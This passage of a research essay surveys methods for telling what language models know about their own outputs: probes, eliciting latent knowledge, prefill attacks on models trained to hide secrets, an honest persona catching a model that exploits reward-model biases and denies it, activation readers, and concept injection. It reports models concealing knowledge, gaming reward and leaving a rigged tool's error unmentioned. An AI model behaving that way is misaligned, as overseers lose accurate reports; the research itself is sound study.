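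Of the four criteria, use matters most for appreciation. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because they want beliefs to guide action. It also separates information the model acts on from information that only a researcher extracts. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" had low probe scores, which is some evidence of use because it links the scores to something the models did. But this is a correlation, and a third factor, such as an unfamiliar name, could have caused both the low scores and the answers.

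### Beyond correctness

The probes described so far concern whether an answer is right, whether a model will approve it, or how stable its support is. They do not test whether a model recognises that a result is new or important. They mostly involve short answers from small open models, since researchers outside a company usually cannot get the activations of its leading models.

Probes can detect some features of what a model is processing. Herrmann and Levinstein mention experiments that recovered the positions of the pieces on an Othello board from a model's activations. A researcher could similarly probe for the feature that defines an invention. For example, if a model designs an enzyme that copies RNA without destroying it, a probe trained on other enzymes might show whether the activations differ between designs that have this property and designs that don't.

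Testing for importance would require different labels, which could be the theorems that mathematicians have singled out in Mathlib, as in Gangloff's work. A probe would have to beat his simple statistical formula, because otherwise its success could come from features that anyone can measure.

Novelty would be even harder to detect. A result missing from a model's training text should produce little sign of recall, and a probe could learn to treat that as a sign of novelty. But an obscure theorem from 1935 or an unpublished false statement might look just as unfamiliar. The test set would need to include both, along with new results that resemble famous ones. If the probe still picked out the new results, it would have detected something more specific than unfamiliarity.

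## Eliciting knowledge a model does not report

A probe detects one property that a researcher chose in advance. Asking the model what it knows about its result would be more convenient, if we could trust the answer. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check its answers.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on the video.

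The model probably had to infer that the diamond would be gone in order to predict that video correctly. If so, the model contains that information, but the video doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

They say a model has given a bad answer despite knowing better if it understands the question, its answer is clearly wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong. The last condition is the hardest to establish. The best sign is that the model correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. A comparable sign in mathematics would be that a model calls a lemma proved but, whenever it uses the lemma, avoids exactly the cases where the lemma fails.

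### A translator and a simulator

Developers can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, such as those about simple break-ins. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer every training question correctly. A direct translator converts the model's picture of the vault into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and developers have no reliable labels for those cases.

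The same problem arises if the question is whether a proof is valid. Suppose the model has the right answer internally in every case:

| Proof | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and clearly correct | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| Contains an obvious mistake | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
| Contains a mistake that experts miss | Invalid | Valid | They get it wrong |
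| Correct, but experts doubt it | Valid | Invalid | They get it wrong |

The last row resembles the unit distance proof, which Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI at first rejected. A simulator of Sawhney would have changed its answer when he did, even if the model's information stayed the same.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stated the difference mathematically. Let Y be the fact in question and y a possible answer:

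- The honest answer is the y with the highest probability P(Y = y | what the model observes), according to the model's own beliefs.
- The simulator's answer is the y with the highest probability P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes).

They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the most reward will be a simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward. Even an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training may make some on harder questions later. With such an evaluator, honest models and simulators earn the same reward in training, so a training method with no other way to choose between them may produce either.

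This second theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show that dishonesty is likely. It also applies only to training that rewards behaviour, so developers might still do better by using the model's activations.

Better labels would help somewhat. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could still pass by simulating a more careful viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would miss any trick that no person could think of.

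*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model while telling it how reliable its evaluator is. In one experiment, a small model judged a user's answers to one-digit addition problems, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each training question came with a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then asked the model to answer for a strict evaluator that had not appeared in training. It approved 21.6% of the wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training, although three of the nine runs failed to improve. A model may be much worse at answering for an evaluator who understands more than any living mathematician, because such an evaluator is harder to imagine than a strict marker of addition.

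### When nobody can supply the label

People can usually settle eventually whether a proof is correct and use the answer as a label, but they may never agree on whether it is important. Timothy Gowers and Thomas Bloom both accepted that the unit distance proof was correct, but Bloom was more reserved about its importance. A theorem can also become important decades later through an unexpected application, so researchers cannot say when a label for its importance will be final.

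The two reporters are also harder to tell apart when the question is about importance, because a result's importance depends partly on what people do with it, while a proof is valid whatever they think of it. If "important" means that mathematicians will come to value the result, a good prediction of their future opinion is close to the right answer. But a simulator of today's experts would repeat their blind spots, whereas a translator would give the model's own estimate of how much the result will matter. Gangloff's test on the Mathlib library required a model to predict how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, so a perfect simulator would have passed it.

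Christiano and colleagues leave such questions out. They consider only a "narrow" version of the problem, in which the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood the situation. They say that judging how good an action's consequences are falls well outside this version.

A researcher could break the question of importance into narrower ones. For the unit distance proof, the researcher could ask the model whether the construction also disproves the 1997 conjecture about equidistant neighbours, or whether the method needs number systems of unbounded degree. These questions have definite answers that mathematicians can check later. A model that answered them correctly would have much of the information about why the result is important, even if nobody could say how to weigh it.

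Elicitation is also harder if the model's concepts do not match ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that understands viruses answering people who think bad air causes the flu. It is unclear what an honest answer about bad air would be. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the model and its developers share a list of variables. When the mismatch is mild, the ampicillin case, *Silvestri v. Grant*, suggests that we can credit a model that consistently separates results with some feature from results without it, even if it has no word for the feature.

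### Models trained to make mistakes

To test an elicitation method, researchers need to be sure what the models know, so they usually train the knowledge into the models themselves. In an early example, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models from small open ones for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model had to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high.

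They then trained linear probes on Alice's questions, where the model's output was correct. Such a probe might learn to detect either the truth or what the model was about to write, just as a reporter might be a translator or a simulator. Testing the probes on Bob's questions distinguished the two, and in the middle layers the probes mostly followed the truth. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes and one trained to follow the truth. Those two probes averaged 0.53 and 0.87. When trained only on easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the method closed 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of just under 0.8.

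This is encouraging, because ELK requires training on easy questions and testing on hard ones. But at least in the addition task, the model could hardly have avoided computing the correct answer, since it has to work out the real sum before it can accept one whose first digit is one too high. By contrast, a model can write a flawed proof without working out where the flaw is.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, though it was not trained on any of Bob's. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* pursues a similar idea for the vault, trying to separate predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. Such a detector would be hard to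 use on discoveries, because a correct proof by a new method might look just as unusual as a deceptive one.

### Models that use a fact and deny it

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- One gives hints about a secret word but never states it.
- One obeys an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but will not reveal what the instruction was.
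- One answers personal questions as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that each model used its secret. When they let the first model hint at any word, for instance, it tended to choose the secret one. This check matters because a model that didn't know its secret would also deny knowing it.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The most effective technique was prefill, in which the researchers wrote the opening of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model with the secret continue. When the researchers used prefill or had that model write the user's side of the conversation, the auditor identified the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. It had five guesses at the instruction, and random guessing would get the gender right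 half the time. Almost no technique worked on the secret word when the researchers asked for it directly.

Methods that read the activations also helped the auditor, though less than prefill did. One lists the words a middle layer would favour if the network stopped there. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same readings from the original model, which had no secret. These generally did not help, so the useful information must have come from the trained model, not the auditor's guesswork.

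Cywiński and colleagues suggest that reading the activations was less successful because a model can refuse to reveal its secret word without retrieving it, so the activations for that reply may contain no trace of the word. Likewise, if a model recognised a flaw while writing a proof, researchers should look for signs of that recognition in the activations from that session, because there may be none in a later session where the model just says that the proof is fine.

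Planted knowledge can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret then appeared throughout those models' activations, and methods that read activations were far better at finding the secret word than they were after the researchers corrected the training.

Prefill has a different weakness when the question is about a discovery, because the opening words can presuppose the answer. "My secret is" presupposes a secret. If we start a model's reply with "The mistake in this proof is", it will probably name a mistake even if the proof is flawless. To learn anything, we would have to try the same opening on valid and flawed proofs and check whether the model names the real fault in the flawed ones.

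### An honest second personality

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra parameters that stay off while the model writes its response. The parameters then switch on, and the model takes on an "honest persona" to review what it wrote.

The test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit made-up biases in the program that scored its answers. One supposed bias favoured mentioning the populations of countries, even where they were irrelevant. The model had also learned never to admit exploiting these biases. Half of the responses in the test exploited a bias.

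| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses cleared | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama reading the same text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, rereading the text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, using the original activations | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The paper's abstract compares 96% with a baseline near 0%, but the 96% is overall accuracy and the baseline is how often the model confessed. The ordinary Llama is a better comparison. It had no information about the made-up biases and still scored 72.2%, so the text evidently contained visible clues. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Dietz and colleagues trained the honest persona, but not the ordinary Llama, to review responses.

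Of the versions in the last two rows, the most accurate has the extra parameters active while the model rereads its response, which changes the activations. The other keeps the activations the model had before the review began, so its 87.3% is a better guide to what information the model had when it wrote the response. That score is still well above the outside reader's.

The honest persona often named the particular bias, which an outsider could not have known about, so it must have had access to something the model had learned. But the model may not have had the bias in mind while writing, since the persona may have recognised the pattern only afterwards, when it read the text.

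Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the persona relied on the model's own reasoning. They trained one version of Gemma 3 12B to review Gemma's responses and another to review responses by Qwen3 14B. Then they paired the responses with the wrong instructions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for Gemma's responses and by 4.5 points for Qwen's. Gemma could have no knowledge of the reasoning behind Qwen's responses, so the researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to latent knowledge. They call this estimate approximate, and it could also reflect other differences between the two sets of responses.

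The method generally worked on kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training, but it was very bad at catching fabricated statistics unless its training had included them. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, an honest persona would have had nothing to confess.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can also train a separate model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) started with a copy of the model they wanted to study. They trained the copy on about a million examples, each pairing activations with a question in ordinary English. Some questions asked whether the underlying text was positive or whether a statement was true, while others asked the copy to predict the words before or after the activations.

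The resulting oracle outperformed earlier methods of reading activations on all three of Cywiński's tests. It identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%.

The oracle may supply the knowledge itself. It is a capable language model, so it might reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. Suppose an oracle reads the activations for a proof and reports that the third step is wrong. The original model may have detected the error, or the oracle may have rebuilt the proof and found the error on its own.

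Karvonen and colleagues used fictional people to test whether an oracle was reading information from a model's activations or recalling it from its own memory. They trained models on the favourite foods, sports and other attributes of 100 invented characters, then gave each model only a character's name. The oracle had learned to read activations from the original model, which had not been trained on these characters, so it could not have recalled the answers. It named the right attribute about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained oracle was right about 5% of the time on the open models. The scores are low, but they are evidence that some of the information came from the activations. The oracle was also not trained to express doubt, so it will usually answer even when it has no basis for an answer.

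Anthropic's researchers removed the need for questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One turns a set of activations into a short written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The better the match, the higher the reward. They measure the match as

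1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

so that 0 means no better than always guessing the mean and 1 means a perfect copy. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, the early descriptions were uninformative, but they improved along with the reconstructions.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 may have noticed a tool's error without reporting it. Researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged the tool it had to use to return 492. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect at the point where it wrote the answer. A separate method confirmed the early calculation, but the evidence that Claude noticed the conflict comes mainly from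 the descriptions.

That evidence needs careful interpretation because the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in the text. They could check only claims about the text, since a claim that the model doubted its answer can't be compared with a passage.

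For such claims, the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. They wanted to know whether Claude suspected it was being tested, even when it did not say so. The descriptions mentioned tests more often during real tests than during ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the test scenarios more realistic. One could check claims about a proof in the same way, by breaking one step and seeing whether the descriptions begin to mention an error. As with probes, the descriptions would also have to do better than an outside model that reads only the proof.

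### When elicitation finds nothing

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the information was there because they had planted it and checked that the model used it. If a method did not find the secret word, the method had failed. Nobody has this assurance when a model makes a discovery. If a model writes a correct proof and no technique gets it to say anything reliable about whether the proof holds, the techniques may have missed what the model knew, or the model may never have recognised that the proof was correct.

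Three tests would help to tell these apart, using many proofs by the same model that mathematicians have since checked.

| Test | If the techniques missed it | If recognition never formed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the checked proofs and apply it to new ones | It beats a good outside reader | It does no better than the outside reader |
| Watch what the model does with its proofs | It builds on correct ones more than on flawed ones | It treats both alike |
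| Change one step so that a proof fails | The activations change in the same way for different kinds of error | They change only as much as the new wording would explain |

In a version of the probe test, Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on Bob's questions with the correct answers as labels, and it closed about 98% of the gap. The correct answers were therefore available in the activations, so if another method did much worse, the fault was in the method. A poor result from the probe would have been harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

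Researchers could also test the elicitation technique on a case that has a known answer and resembles the discovery as closely as possible. For example, they could train a model to act on the fact that a particular proof is valid while denying that it knows this. If the technique detects that knowledge but finds none about the model's own new proof, that is some evidence that the model never recognized what it had produced. The planted knowledge should be no more prominent than natural knowledge would be, or the technique will pass the test too easily.

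Successful elicitation can also mislead about timing. A model asked whether its proof is valid may check the proof for the first time and answer correctly, in which case it recognised what it had produced only once it was asked. Evidence of earlier recognition has to come from activations that the model computed before the question.

The probe test is less useful for importance, because the labels may only reflect mathematicians' current taste. It is easier to observe which results the model chooses to develop. If it repeatedly chooses ones that later prove fruitful over equally correct ones that lead nowhere, it probably has some information about importance, even if its statements about importance are uninformative.

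## Experiments that alter a model's internal states

A probe may show that a model's activations differ between correct and flawed proofs, but not that the model uses this difference. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. If the model picked its correct proofs before the change but picks a flawed one afterwards, its choice depends on the activations they changed.

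Many of these experiments begin by finding a pattern of activations that represents a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found the pattern for bread by recording a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Concept injection adds such a pattern to the model's activations in another conversation. If h is the activation at some layer, v the pattern and s a chosen strength, the model continues its computation with h + sv in place of h.

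### A word the model did not choose

People sometimes use prefill to get round a model's safeguards, so developers train models to resist it. Lindsey used it to test whether Claude models can tell what they had been about to say:

1. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind.
2. Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread".
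3. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.
4. In other trials, Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations for the sentence, so that the concept was present before the reply.

Models typically called the word an accident without the injection, but with it they more often claimed to have meant the word, and they made up reasons for having thought of it. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 gave a reason for "bread", found it bizarre and withdrew the claim. Lindsey did not count such answers as disowning the word, which may make the effect look slightly stronger than it was.

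Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and tested several simpler explanations.

| Simpler explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance makes a model accept the word | Inject the pattern for an unrelated word | The matching word had a larger effect |
| The concept only has to be active when the model answers | Inject "bread" after the reply, while the model reads the question about it | No similar effect |
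| The injection replaces the sentence in the model's activations | In a related experiment, ask the model to copy the sentence and, separately, to name the injected concept | Models succeeded at both well above chance |

The test with the later injection is the most informative. The concept was active while the model considered its answer, but the model claimed the word only if the concept had been present before the reply. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other released Claude models showed a smaller one. Lindsey measured the effect against whichever control left less room for improvement.

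A model could answer the question by rereading the sentence and working out what it would probably have said, or by using activations left over from when it was about to reply. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the answer must depend at least partly on the earlier activations. These models therefore have some access to what they were about to say, although intending to say a single word is very simple.

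In these two kinds of trial, an unplanned "bread" is like something a chemist invents by accident, while a "bread" that matches an earlier concept is like something the chemist set out to make. A model that can tell these apart could help to show whether it had an idea before it produced a result. Even if it disowned the result, it could still have recognised it afterwards.

However, the experiment also produced a false claim of intent. Lindsey chose both the word and the concept, so the model had not, in any ordinary sense, meant to say "bread", and its explanation was invented. The injection worked like a forged, backdated notebook entry, which is a good reason to keep the courts' demand for corroboration. A model's claim to have planned something is evidence that a matching state came first, but it does not show where that state came from. A hint in a user's prompt might leave a similar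 trace, and the model might then claim the user's idea as its own.

### Replacing the stored question

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied a slightly richer intention, the topic of a whole reply. For example, they asked the open model Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting. The version trained as an assistant tended to choose the same food each time, while the version without that training varied its choice much more. The assistant therefore seems to choose a topic before it writes the first word.

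Asvin G. and Lindsey told the model there was a 50% chance that they had written the start of its reply. It had to answer the question and then say whether they had. A model draws on earlier words through stored numbers called keys and values. The researchers replaced those for "Think of a food" with the ones from a request to describe haggis, without changing the text.

When the reply began with the researchers' words "Haggis is", this replacement made the opening fit. Before it, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99%, depending on the subject, to the verdict that somebody had prefilled its reply. The replacement lowered this to below 1% in four of the five subjects and to 16% in the fifth, chemical elements.

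The researchers also tried the reverse. They let the model choose its own food, then replaced the stored question so that the choice no longer fitted. When they made the replacement at the right moment, the model wrongly reported a prefill in all eight subjects they tried. When they replaced the question from the first word of the reply, it did so in only five, so this half of the experiment is less convincing.

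Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its reply with a stored intention. But the stored numbers also carry information about what the user asked. The model may have checked whether "Haggis is" suited a request to describe haggis, which it could do without a stored intention. This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment with single words, because the injected concept was unrelated to the request.

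More surprisingly, the replacement still worked when the researchers made it after the reply was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. So nothing the model computed while writing had settled the verdict, even though it had been told from the start to give one. Langer's group was in a similar position with its X-ray photographs. If models judge their proofs in the same way, a correct verdict may show only that the necessary information was available earlier.

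Something in the model does react earlier, as it reads. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read their own replies and one another's, and each model was most certain about the next word when reading its own. In Llama, part of this effect comes from a pattern that tracks how surprising the latest word was. But the verdict on prefilling did not depend on that pattern. When the researchers kept only the part of the replacement's effect that involved surprise, the verdict did not change, and keeping only the rest reproduced the full effect. Similarly, a model might become less certain after a faulty step in a proof without that changing what it later says about the proof.

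The model's explanations also deserve less weight than its verdicts. In a published example about colours, it correctly reported a prefill and explained that one phrase was more poetic than its usual tone. The researchers had suggested looking for changes of style. If the verdict came from comparing the reply with the stored question, style was not the reason for it.

### Noticing an added concept

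Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported detecting one.

To succeed, a model had to report the injected thought before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own words. In one trial that did not qualify, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and then changed its answer. When Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the models did not become more likely to say yes, so the injections were not just making them agreeable.

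By these figures, a report of an injected thought is much more informative than a denial. If a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, almost every report of a thought will be right. But if we treat every failure as a denial, the concept was still there in about 44% of denials (0.8 out of 1.8). A model's denial that it noticed anything special about its proof may be unreliable in the same way.

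Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its own state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the model must not have inferred the state from its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before putting it into words, and Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this. A model can recognise a correct proof without meeting these conditions, but it needs some access to its earlier states if we are to rely on its account of what it recognised while writing the proof.

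### How much the prompt matters

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model's answer can depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. They injected a concept into the activations of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model therefore had to rely on what remained from the first exchange.

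| Prompt | Probability of "yes" without injection | Probability of "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question and basic explanation | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document on how models could introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document described how information from earlier words reaches later ones and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With it, the model was about 50 times as likely to say yes after an injection as without one. Without the document, the ratio was only 1.5. (These are the probabilities the model gave to the word "yes", so the researchers could measure differences that would rarely show up in its actual answers.)

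A document arguing that models can introspect raised the rate of false claims by only 0.6 percentage points. The injection hardly affected answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by as much as 25.8 points. Some of the apparent detection may therefore come from a general increase in uncertainty.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near the end of the network, then fell sharply in the last few layers. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having internal states, although they did not test this. They cite work by Macar and colleagues on another open model, Gemma 3 27B, in which removing patterns linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8%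 to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%.

So a model's denial may reflect its training or the wording of the question. But a prompt that improves one model's accuracy can reduce another's. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%. For Qwen, the most accurate of the 24 prompts combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text. Nobody has a good explanation for this, so a researcher asking a model about its own discovery should first try many prompts on cases with known answers.

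The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list. In the best condition, it gave "programming" a probability of 99.9% when that was the concept, but it never identified cats or bread. It could have picked correctly without recognising an injection because, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, the concept may have persisted and influenced the choice. They cite experiments by Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to the text. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying it as a change to their own states.

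### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Concept injection tests a concept that the researcher has chosen. The Jacobian lens instead lists concepts that a model is poised to mention, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it for Claude models in four steps:

1. They took the activation for one token at one layer and calculated how a very small change to it would affect the final layer, both for that token and for later ones.
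2. They collected these effects in a table called a Jacobian matrix.
3. They averaged the matrices over many positions in 1,000 texts.
4. To read a new activation, they multiplied it by the average matrix and used the model's normal last step to convert the result into a score for every word or piece of a word.

In symbols, with h for the activation, J for the average matrix and W for the matrix that turns final activations into scores:

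J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a pattern may lead to the word "spider" in one text for reasons specific to that text. If it tends to lead to "spider" across many texts, the model is probably ready to use the concept of a spider more generally.

The lens also gives a pattern for each word, so the researchers could swap two concepts. If an activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they would change it to 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leave the rest unchanged. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer, and swapping it for "rugby" made Claude say rugby.

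The lens picks out patterns by their effect on words, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built patterns for concepts using Lindsey's method and split each one into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The part that the lens could express accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A probe could easily find a concept in the remainder, even though the concept would have little effect there on what the model reports.

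### Using a concept to reason

The better evidence comes from concepts that the model used but did not mention. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, replacing the unspoken concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

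In another example, Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, and the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme before Claude had begun the line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the plan was already affecting what Claude wrote. This is closer to conception than the "bread" experiment, because the model had an idea and carried it out. A plan for a proof would have many more parts, but researchers could test it the same way, by replacing one planned step and checking whether the argument changes to fit.

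Many abilities do not depend on these concepts. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its internal concept of "Spanish" with "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. It also still noticed when somebody had inserted a French sentence.

The lens may therefore miss recognition. If "error" does not appear in the lens while a model reads a flawed proof, the model may still have detected the error in another way. Some information also appears only when a task calls for it. Claude can break lines of text at the right length without any number appearing in the lens, but numbers appear when it is asked how long a line is. Similarly, the lens might not show "valid" after a proof until someone asks whether the proof is valid.

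Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens concepts at each position, except words the model was about to write. The heaviest version of this reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step almost to zero. Claude could still classify the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage, but it did much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. On school mathematics problems, it coped better when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results internally. In a long proof, much of the relevant information may therefore be in the chain of thought.

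Removing concepts also made Claude's descriptions more mechanical, both of its own experience and of how another person might feel on opening an unexpected letter. Claude may therefore be drawing on a general ability to write about experience in both cases, which is a further reason to discount its expressions of surprise at a discovery.

### Disagreement about the workspace

The paper's title refers to a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. The theory holds that the brain does most of its work in separate specialised processes, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers, welcomed the paper as a landmark. They find good evidence that Claude makes information widely available, but only preliminary signs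 that it monitors itself.

Self-monitoring is closer to appreciation, because it includes detecting one's own errors and knowing what one does not know. Dehaene and Naccache recommended testing whether the lens concepts carry this information. Gurnee and colleagues have since found that "damn" and other words about failure appear after Claude is told to suppress a thought and fails. This suggests that Claude registers some of its failures, but checking whether it followed an instruction is much easier than checking a proof.

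Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from human minds, including the lack of a body and of lasting memories of past conversations. These differences matter for whether Claude has experiences, but they matter less for appreciation, which is judged by what Claude knows.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, includes a response by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of concepts that it can report and use in reasoning. They are not yet convinced that these concepts form a single connected system, since different concepts could become available in different ways. If so, information about a proof's validity might be available when the model answers a question but not when it decides what to work on next.

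Butlin and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which the researchers prefilled Claude's reply with a choice that went against its preferences. The lens showed "BUT", yet Claude continued without arguing for the option it preferred. A model can therefore register a conflict with its output without acting on it. If the same happened with a flawed proof, the model would not tell the user about the flaw.

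Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In his commentary, he reports that swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model said. He did not replicate the results for poetry and arithmetic, but he thinks mistakes in his set-up or a weaker model could explain this. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that the model's internal patterns for pairs such as France and Paris are related, so changing one partly changes the other.

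Nanda raises another objection to experiments in which the altered model writes at length. Adding the pattern for a word may just make the model more likely to write that word, which then affects everything it writes afterward. If a researcher adds the pattern for "important" and the model calls its theorem important, that would be no evidence that it had assessed the theorem. A better test would look at a decision the model can make without using the word.

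### An experiment on a new result

These studies are reasonable evidence that some models have limited access to what they had planned and to the concepts they are currently using. The studies altered concepts such as bread, haggis, spiders and Spanish, but did not test whether a model recognises that something it has just produced is new or important. To test that, researchers would need a model that has just produced a new result, which they later verify, and would need to compare it with matched results that are wrong or already known.

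Researchers could give a model many modest mathematical problems and save every attempt along with the model's activations. After the session, they could check the proofs in Lean, and specialists could search for earlier publications of the results. Nobody would tell the model which results were correct or which problems were open.

| Result the model has just produced | Correct? | New? | What comparing it with the first row tests |
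|---|---|---|---|
| Significant new theorem | Yes | Yes | (The case of interest) |
| Similar theorem with a flawed proof | No | No valid result | Recognition of correctness |
| Similar theorem already in the literature | Yes | No | Recognition of novelty |
| New theorem that specialists consider minor | Yes | Yes | Recognition of importance |

The results should be alike in length, field and style. The known theorems should include obscure ones from the model's training text and others that appeared only after its training ended. Without a search tool, the model has no access to the later ones, so treating them as new would not be a failure of judgement.

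The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. The model produces a batch of results and chooses which to submit to a journal, before anyone comments on them. It gives only their numbers, and the researchers shuffle the order.
2. In half of the batches, the researchers find the average difference in activations between valid and flawed proofs, measured at the end of each proof.
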